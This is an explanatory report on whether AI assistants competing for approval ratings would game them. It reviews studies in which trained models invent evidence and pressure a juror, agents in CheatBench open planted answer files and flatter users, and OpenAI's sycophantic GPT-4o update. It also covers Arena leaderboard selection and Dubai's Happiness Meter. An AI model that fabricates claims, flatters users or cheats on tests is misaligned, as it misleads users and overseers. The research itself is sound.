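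El and Zou tested one trained model on real people. Participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is very close to the result with simulated customers, so in this case the simulation predicted people's choices well. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as livelier writing. The test covered only 49 products, and at a rate of 2.60% only about one of those pitches would contain a misrepresentation.

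The experiment suggests that, in a happiness contest, selecting for approval can make dishonesty more common even when most of the behaviour it rewards is harmless. The increase may be too small to notice in a sample of a few dozen messages.

### Approval without a rival

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from that of seeking approval, because the audience chose between two messages in every condition. Separating them would require also training the same models on ratings of one message at a time. If dishonesty rose just as much, the presence of a rival message would not matter. Both messages also came from the same model during training, so the competition was between two drafts rather than two companies.

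Other experiments, including those by Williams and colleagues, show that a model can learn dishonest tactics without a rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to persuade a simulated juror. The model played the prosecutor in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. It had a fixed list of evidence for each case, which made invented evidence easy to detect. After three rounds of argument, its reward depended on how far the juror's stated probability of conviction had risen.

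The juror in the main test was stubborn and started at 10%. Before training, the smaller of two Qwen models raised that figure by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also pressed the juror more, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". The trained models also made up more when Wei and colleagues used them to sell a house and give nutrition advice.

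Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were logical arguments, and the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from the others. Some of the invention may not have been deliberate, because the models became worse during training at recognising their own false claims when asked about them directly.

Wei and colleagues then compared remedies. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Models taught to recognise invented evidence spotted it almost perfectly, but used about as many bad tactics as before. A direct penalty worked better, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of bad tactic, when the largest possible gain with the stubborn juror was 0.9. Bad tactics fell by more than half, but the penalised models became only about a quarter more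 persuasive than before training. Without a penalty, the smaller model had become about three-quarters more persuasive, and the larger had more than doubled its persuasive effect.

The best results came from adding the penalty to models that had first been trained on honest arguments written by a stronger model. But the model that imposed the penalties also counted the bad tactics afterwards, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to bad tactics that it missed.

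Competition could still make dishonesty worse. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses and classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Nobody had prompted the agents to deceive. They sent misaligned emails more often when their stock was low and after receiving one, so dishonesty may spread between competitors. But the study had no comparison group without competition, and the rate of misaligned emails fell during the simulation.

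Competition can also divide the audience, so that each model learns from different people. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. The two models then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a smaller experiment, differences fell from 31.9% to 3.8% when both models learned from the same general population. If assistants competed for happiness ratings in the same way, each might adapt to whatever pleased its existing users.

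### How often current agents take a shortcut

Training experiments usually involve small models. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents that were current in September 2026, without training them further. These agents are language models with tools that let them, for example, open files and run programs.

Each test gives the agent a difficult task and makes clear that it should do the work itself, for instance because an employer is assessing its ability. The test also contains a planted clue that leads to a shortcut. An agent asked to work out where a photograph was taken might find that the image file mentions another file with the coordinates. Opening that other file counts as cheating, but noticing the clue doesn't. The overall score averages ten categories of task, including mathematics, creative writing, protein design and board games.

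Nine of the categories measure how often agents cheat. In the other, which measures sycophancy, agents estimate the probability of an uncertain event with and without a hint about what the user hopes or believes. For example, a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst and mentions a plan to invest in an AI company. The sycophancy score is the average shift towards the user's side, as a percentage of the largest possible shift.

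| Agent | Overall score (%) | Sycophancy score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 11 |

Sycophancy is the category closest to a contest for users' approval, and an agent's overall score is a poor predictor of how sycophantic it is. Grok 4.7 has the highest overall score but is less sycophantic than most of the others. An agent that readily opens an answer file may therefore be no more inclined than others to flatter people for a better happiness rating. The scores don't show how common sycophancy is, because Phan and colleagues chose forecasting questions on which models had already shifted their answers in earlier tests.

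The high cheating rates partly reflect tasks in which honest work could not succeed. The creative writing grader accepted only text nearly identical to a hidden reference, and the protein checker accepted only sequences that the researchers had planted. Agents could fix the software bugs honestly, and on those tasks three of the nine never looked for the existing solution, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 68% of them. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that models trained on a neutral juror invented evidence in 73% of cases, while models trained on a stubborn juror did so in nearly all cases. Both results suggest that gaming becomes more common when honest effort brings little reward. A happiness contest could easily create that situation, since an assistant may be able to do little about a user's illness or debts.

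More capable agents may also find more ways to game a score. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents, and were less likely to use the ones they found. Cheating rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its maker's software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

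A simple reminder can help a lot. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. A developer running a happiness contest could also tell every assistant not to influence the survey, but selection by score favours any assistant that ignores the instruction without being caught. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful throughout, yet training on the audience's choices still made most of the measured problems more common.

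## Trials that followed people's wellbeing

A contest judged on ratings can pick the wrong winner if people give high ratings to things that don't benefit them later. Since 2025, several research teams have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI conversation and recorded what they liked. Most also checked how people were doing days, weeks or months later. Because nobody had trained the assistants in these trials to raise a wellbeing score, the results can show how much assistants could game ratings, but not whether a contest would lead them to do so.

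### Flattery in disputes with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI takes their side in a dispute. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

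Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The first and third experiments had appeared in a preprint in October 2025. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with sycophantic replies than with critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

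| Answer | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

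People preferred the flattering replies, although these replies made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. People thought less of a reply if they believed an AI had written it, but this belief did not reduce the reply's influence on their judgement. Many people may not recognise the flattery. Stanford University's report on the research (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

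None of the three experiments measured happiness. Refusing to apologise also isn't always a mistake, and some participants in the third experiment may well have been in the right, since the researchers asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts. The researchers also compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved, so the differences could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, and not only from flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

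Later experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include neutral replies, which a model produced by removing any validating language from its first draft. In one experiment with 1,099 people, compared with a neutral conversation, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Criticism may therefore explain some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

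### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, depending on their group. A fourth group used no AI. After individual conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood than people who had talked to the other two, and rated the conversation as more helpful.

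Despite these advantages, affective wellbeing did not differ between people using the three kinds of assistant. People with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that offers effortless understanding makes friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

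The drop in social satisfaction is less certain than the higher ratings, because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. The researchers also chose topics where flattery could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary use, where many conversations are about recipes or spreadsheets.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

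A developer who ranked these assistants by ratings or by direct choice would therefore pick the sycophantic one. The loss to users would be small, about 0.2 points of social satisfaction on a seven-point scale, but the ratings would not show it.

### How appeal changes over a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people's first impressions of an AI last. The researchers modified the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user. The warmest joked and claimed to have feelings and lived experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

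In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. Averaged over the month, people found the two kinds equally helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers often use in training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking AI later on.

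But the warm versions were still ahead after a month, so collecting the same ratings later would not have changed the winner. The gap was shrinking by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate it would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but nobody tested whether the trend would continue.

People were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the four weeks. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A contest scored by how often people return could therefore favour these versions more strongly over time, even as people enjoy them less. About 23% of all participants came to like their assistant less while becoming sadder to leave it. The researchers estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding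 one.

The greater appeal did not measurably improve wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing with standard questionnaires at the start and end of the month. The difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect also faded.

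One comparison suggests that the conversations people prefer at first can be worse for their wellbeing. The researchers had also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. In the first session, people found the emotional conversations more engaging and likeable. After a month, those who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A second trial, in which people had only one conversation, suggests that the political conversations did some good and the emotional ones had little effect. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

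Which conversations came out ahead depended on the rating question. Averaged over the month, people rated the emotional conversations 4 points less helpful than the political ones, so helpfulness ratings would have favoured the political conversations, which were the better option. Likeability ratings would still have favoured the emotional ones.

Competing for ratings would also push warmth only so far, because people preferred the moderately relationship-seeking version and the warmest one put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking over that period. The typical 2025 model was still somewhat less warm than the version people liked best, so developers who follow ratings may still have a reason to make their assistants warmer.

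### The effect of familiarity

Ratings can also rise simply because people get used to an assistant. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in a five-day trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). Participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the AI knew nothing about the user, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days.

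With all three versions, people felt closer to the assistant and found it more competent and useful, by about 0.15 points per session. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these trends. The results include no measure of wellbeing, so it isn't clear whether the assistants became more useful or only seemed to. Kirk and colleagues found no such rise in helpfulness over four weeks, so familiarity may not always raise ratings.

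If it does, an assistant with long-standing users has an advantage over an equally good newcomer. After five sessions at this rate, the lead would be about 0.6 points, which is more than the sycophantic chatbot's 0.46-point lead on quality when people discussed real conflicts.

Asking an AI for advice may also affect how comfortable people are asking other people. Participants whose assistant had no personal information, or only summaries of past conversations, ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose assistant had the questionnaire profile stayed as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. The drop in comfort resembles the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but every participant used an AI, so the trial cannot show that the AI caused it.

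### Mood after a conversation and weeks later

The largest trial of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. Each participant had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In eight groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the researchers had told the model to emphasise safety, give concrete advice, or use personal details about the participant. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests.

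Participants answered questionnaires before the conversation, right after it and two to three weeks later. The questions covered mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life, and the researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues report that the hobby conversations gave people a lift. Two to three weeks later it had worn off, and the groups differed by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among people who discussed a problem, those whose assistant had their personal details did slightly better at follow-up than the rest, but no better than the hobby group.

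The personal advice had more effect on what people did. At follow-up, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with about 60% in the hobby group, where the AI also made suggestions.

Developers could reach different conclusions about these conversations depending on what they measured. A developer who surveyed people right afterwards would choose the assistant that talks about hobbies. One who counted how often people followed advice would choose one of the advisers. One who measured wellbeing weeks later would have no reason to prefer any of the assistants.

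A short-lived gain counts if the target is how people feel from day to day, but a survey taken when the gain is largest exaggerates it. If a conversation makes someone one point happier for an hour, it raises their average over a 16-hour waking day by about 0.06 points, but a survey at the end of the conversation records the full point.

Asking people whether the advice helped is not a reliable alternative. At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. The pattern was the same in the hobby group, so it doesn't show that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better for other reasons. An assistant that asked only those who took its advice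 would look more helpful than it was.

A 20-minute conversation of any kind is unlikely to have a large effect on wellbeing weeks later, so the null result is weak evidence about the effects of regular use. The trial also cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none, because every group talked to an AI.

### A longer trial that found benefits

AI conversations can produce gains in wellbeing that last for months. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied 977 Israeli university students who were in emotional distress and wanted support. For 12 weeks, one group used Kai, a conversational AI that combines open-ended chat with daily mood check-ins and exercises from established therapies. Another group attended group therapy, and a third stayed on a waiting list. The table shows average wellbeing on a standard questionnaire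 scored from 0 to 100.

| Group | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational AI | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Group therapy | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Waiting list | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

Students who used the AI also became less anxious and more satisfied with their lives than students in the other two groups. If assistants really differ this much in how much good they do, a contest between them could select for those that do more.

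Some of the difference probably comes from the trial's design. Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, which may affect their answers. By the end of the 12 weeks, the gap between the AI group and the waiting-list group had widened by 9.1 points, of which 2.6 came from a decline in the waiting-list group. The later figures cover only the 64% of students who completed the last questionnaire, and those who stopped responding may have fared differently. The trial tested a purpose-built programme, with clinicians who reviewed signs of acute distress, so its results may not apply to a general assistant.

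The lonelier students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely, and greater use was associated with larger reductions in anxiety. In *Living with AI Companions*, sustained use of Character.AI instead predicted lower wellbeing. That study surveyed people twice, about a year apart, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The associations were also very small, and the second survey measured wellbeing and time with other people together, so people may have become unhappy before their time with others changed. A developer cannot tell from usage figures alone whether a lonely person who talks to an AI every day is recovering or withdrawing from other people.

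### What self-reports and averages can miss

Nearly all of these results depend on people's own answers, which don't always match what they do. In the DeepMind trial, the rate at which people shared personal details grew faster if their assistant remembered earlier conversations. But when asked, the people with that assistant did not report having opened up more.

A few of the trials also recorded behaviour. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to their assistant at the end of the study, which took extra time. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single one. These results support what people said about their willingness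 to apologise and their attachment to the assistant, but neither behaviour measures happiness.

Self-reports could be less trustworthy in a contest than they were in these trials, where the researchers asked the questions themselves and the assistants had nothing to gain from the answers. The trials therefore provide no evidence on whether assistants would manipulate the measure.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group, like the susceptible 2% of simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. If an assistant lowered the wellbeing of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, one of the most precise of these studies, could not have detected so small a drop.

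Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm by counting people whose depression or anxiety became markedly worse. Between 6% and 8% of people in every group did, with no sign that personal advice made a difference. But the researchers had filtered out potentially harmful replies, and each group contained only about 256 people. An increase of two percentage points would have added about five people to the 15 to 20 in each group who got worse anyway.

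## AI products and public services judged by satisfaction scores

Companies and governments already choose products and judge services by how satisfied people say they are. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. This is the clearest public case of a company using satisfaction scores to choose a version it later regretted. In other cases, such as the screens on which people rate Dubai's government services by choosing one of three faces, high scores could come from good service, gaming or both.

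### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by scoring its replies on several criteria, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. These scores are called reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

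OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how changing them can matter. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 on the main signal and 5 from users, and a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins 7.2 to 6.8.

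*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a second round of selection after training. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

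The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts, although they were not specifically looking for sycophancy. The company's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. It chose to go by users' approval rather than the testers' impressions.

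The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a second test of approval will register this as an improvement. The testers' judgement was the only check that gave a different result.

If a company keeps updates only when its user figures improve, it can favour flattery even when training does not. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares each such decision to a step of reinforcement learning. One release decision provides far less information than thousands of training steps, but the effect can build up over many releases.

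OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, three days after the rollback, it promised to change its release process by adding sycophancy tests, inviting some users to try new versions early, and giving more weight to its testers. It would also block a release over behaviour problems even if the user trial went well.

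These accounts are good evidence that approval ratings helped select a more flattering model, since OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake and the journalists' sources broadly agree. They are weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. No one published a measure of whether HH made its users happier or less happy.

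The complaints came quickly because the flattery was blatant, but milder flattery lasted longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

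The journalists also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest the harm could be serious, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or whether training on users' ratings contributed.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common on free accounts and 75% less common on paid ones.

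This suggests that a developer can greatly reduce a form of gaming once it knows what to look for. But, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, part of the improvement may come from subtler flattery that the scoring misses.

OpenAI also began to publish estimates of how many users showed signs of distress or dependence. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, but that share is too small to show up in an average satisfaction score.

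OpenAI reported large improvements in how ChatGPT responded to users who showed signs of emotional reliance on it. In difficult test conversations, an automated grader rated 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The two results have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so it is hard to say how good any grader is.

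Georgetown Law (2025) questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether they could influence decisions that affected revenue. It also noted OpenAI's warning that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a later improvement reflects a better model or a different way of measuring.

By 2026, OpenAI was testing models in long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, gives results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but has no separate section on sycophancy. On emotional reliance, the new default model for paying users gave acceptable replies in 96.1% of cases, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. On self-harm, the rate of acceptable replies fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. But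 trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

The company had faced the same kind of conflict in April 2025, when its testers disliked a model that did well with users. This time the live trials measured undesirable replies as well as approval, so they were more relevant to users' safety. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, and problems in them may be too rare to show up in a live trial.

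OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 on emotional reliance among users under 18. The model also tied for the lowest sycophancy score in *CheatBench*, an outside test.

All these tests assess the model's replies, so finding out how users are doing requires asking them. OpenAI had started to do this before the flattering update, and published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) with the MIT Media Lab that March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the work included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

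*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which gives better evidence of cause. The trial assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the effect probably doesn't depend on flattery. Some said they had asked other people for help that they would otherwise have got from AI.

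A satisfaction survey inside ChatGPT would probably miss this effect, because users may be happy with the help they get and not notice how much less they talk to colleagues. But loneliness is only one part of wellbeing, and the trial does not show whether ChatGPT makes people better or worse off overall.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of its assistant Claude, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This too is a correlation, and the company was studying its own product.

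OpenAI continued to watch usage. In August 2025, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. More people might come back because the product had improved, but daily return was also one of the measures HH had won on.

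### Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. Companies use high rankings to advertise their models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site and made public only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site.

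The best-scoring variant leads partly because of luck and partly because voters really do like some variants more than others. To measure luck's role, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

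The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing more variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this gain disappears as new votes come in.

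The operators also point out, correctly, that the difference between the two identical models is within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only the better score benefits from that error. The margins that Singh and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points above their average, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 53%. LMArena's estimate is lower because the standard error shrinks with more votes.

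LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says every company may test as many models as the site has room for, that it published its rules in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Large companies test more because they develop more. LMArena agreed to one change. If a company tests more than ten variants at once, the winner's score will be labelled "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes.

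Collecting new votes removes the luck from a model's score, but not any advantage from a style that voters enjoy. LMArena argues that lasting gains come from substantial improvements in the model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This argument holds if voters prefer the models that serve people best. The programmer Simon Willison thought an earlier reply from LMArena had missed the main point, that companies could try dozens of models, publish the best score and hide the rest.

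Meta has not published its private scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it gained. In its launch announcement, Meta attributed the high Arena score to an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the model it released. When the released model later appeared on the leaderboard, it ranked much lower.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a company could train a model to suit the site's users. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, with no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that models can specialise in Arena-style questions, but not that this training would win over human voters.

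### Dubai's Happiness Meter

Government offices can compete on satisfaction too. In 2014, Dubai's digital government office, Smart Dubai, introduced the Happiness Meter. After using a public service, people could choose a happy, neutral or unhappy face on a screen at the counter or on a website. The city ranked its agencies publicly by the results. Smart Dubai reported more than 22.5 million votes by the end of 2018 and a score of 90% for that year.

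The Meter made bad offices quick and easy to spot, and a public ranking gave managers a strong reason to fix whatever annoyed people, such as long queues. A score of 90% may well reflect good service, but the ranking also gave managers a reason to influence who voted.

Suppose 80% of an office's customers are pleased and 20% are not, and one in ten of each group votes by pressing a happy or unhappy face. The office scores 80%. If staff then encourage pleased customers to vote, and one in five of them does, the score rises to 89%, although the service is the same. Collecting more votes, even millions, would not correct this bias. People may also press the happy face out of politeness if the clerk is watching.

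There appears to be no public independent check of the Meter's scores and no documented case of an agency gaming them. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that gaming was rare, since only the agencies and the city had the detailed records. Dubai's government also sends mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and report on the service. A friendly request to press a button is less likely to influence them, but the same government runs both schemes.

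Dubai also has a separate customer happiness survey, which reported 93.8% for 2024. The survey and the Meter use different methods, so this figure does not show that satisfaction has risen since the Meter's 90% in 2018. Neither measures how happy people in Dubai are with their lives, since someone can be pleased with how fast they renewed their driving licence and unhappy about everything else.

### Hospital payments tied to patient surveys

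The effects of patient satisfaction scores are better studied. Since October 2012, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has based part of what it pays hospitals on a patient survey. The survey goes to a random sample of patients between two days and six weeks after they leave hospital. It asks, for example, how well doctors and nurses communicated and whether the room was quiet.

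Medicare now holds back 2% of each participating hospital's basic payments and redistributes the money according to performance. The patient survey makes up a quarter of the performance score, so it accounts for about 0.5% of those payments. This gives hospitals a much weaker incentive to raise their survey scores than a contest that keeps only the winner would.

Doctors worried that the payments would reward them for giving patients what they asked for. Zgierska, Rabago and Miller surveyed 155 doctors for *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (2014). Almost half believed the pressure for good ratings led to inappropriate care, such as unnecessary antibiotics or opioids. The sample was small, and because participation was voluntary, doctors with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

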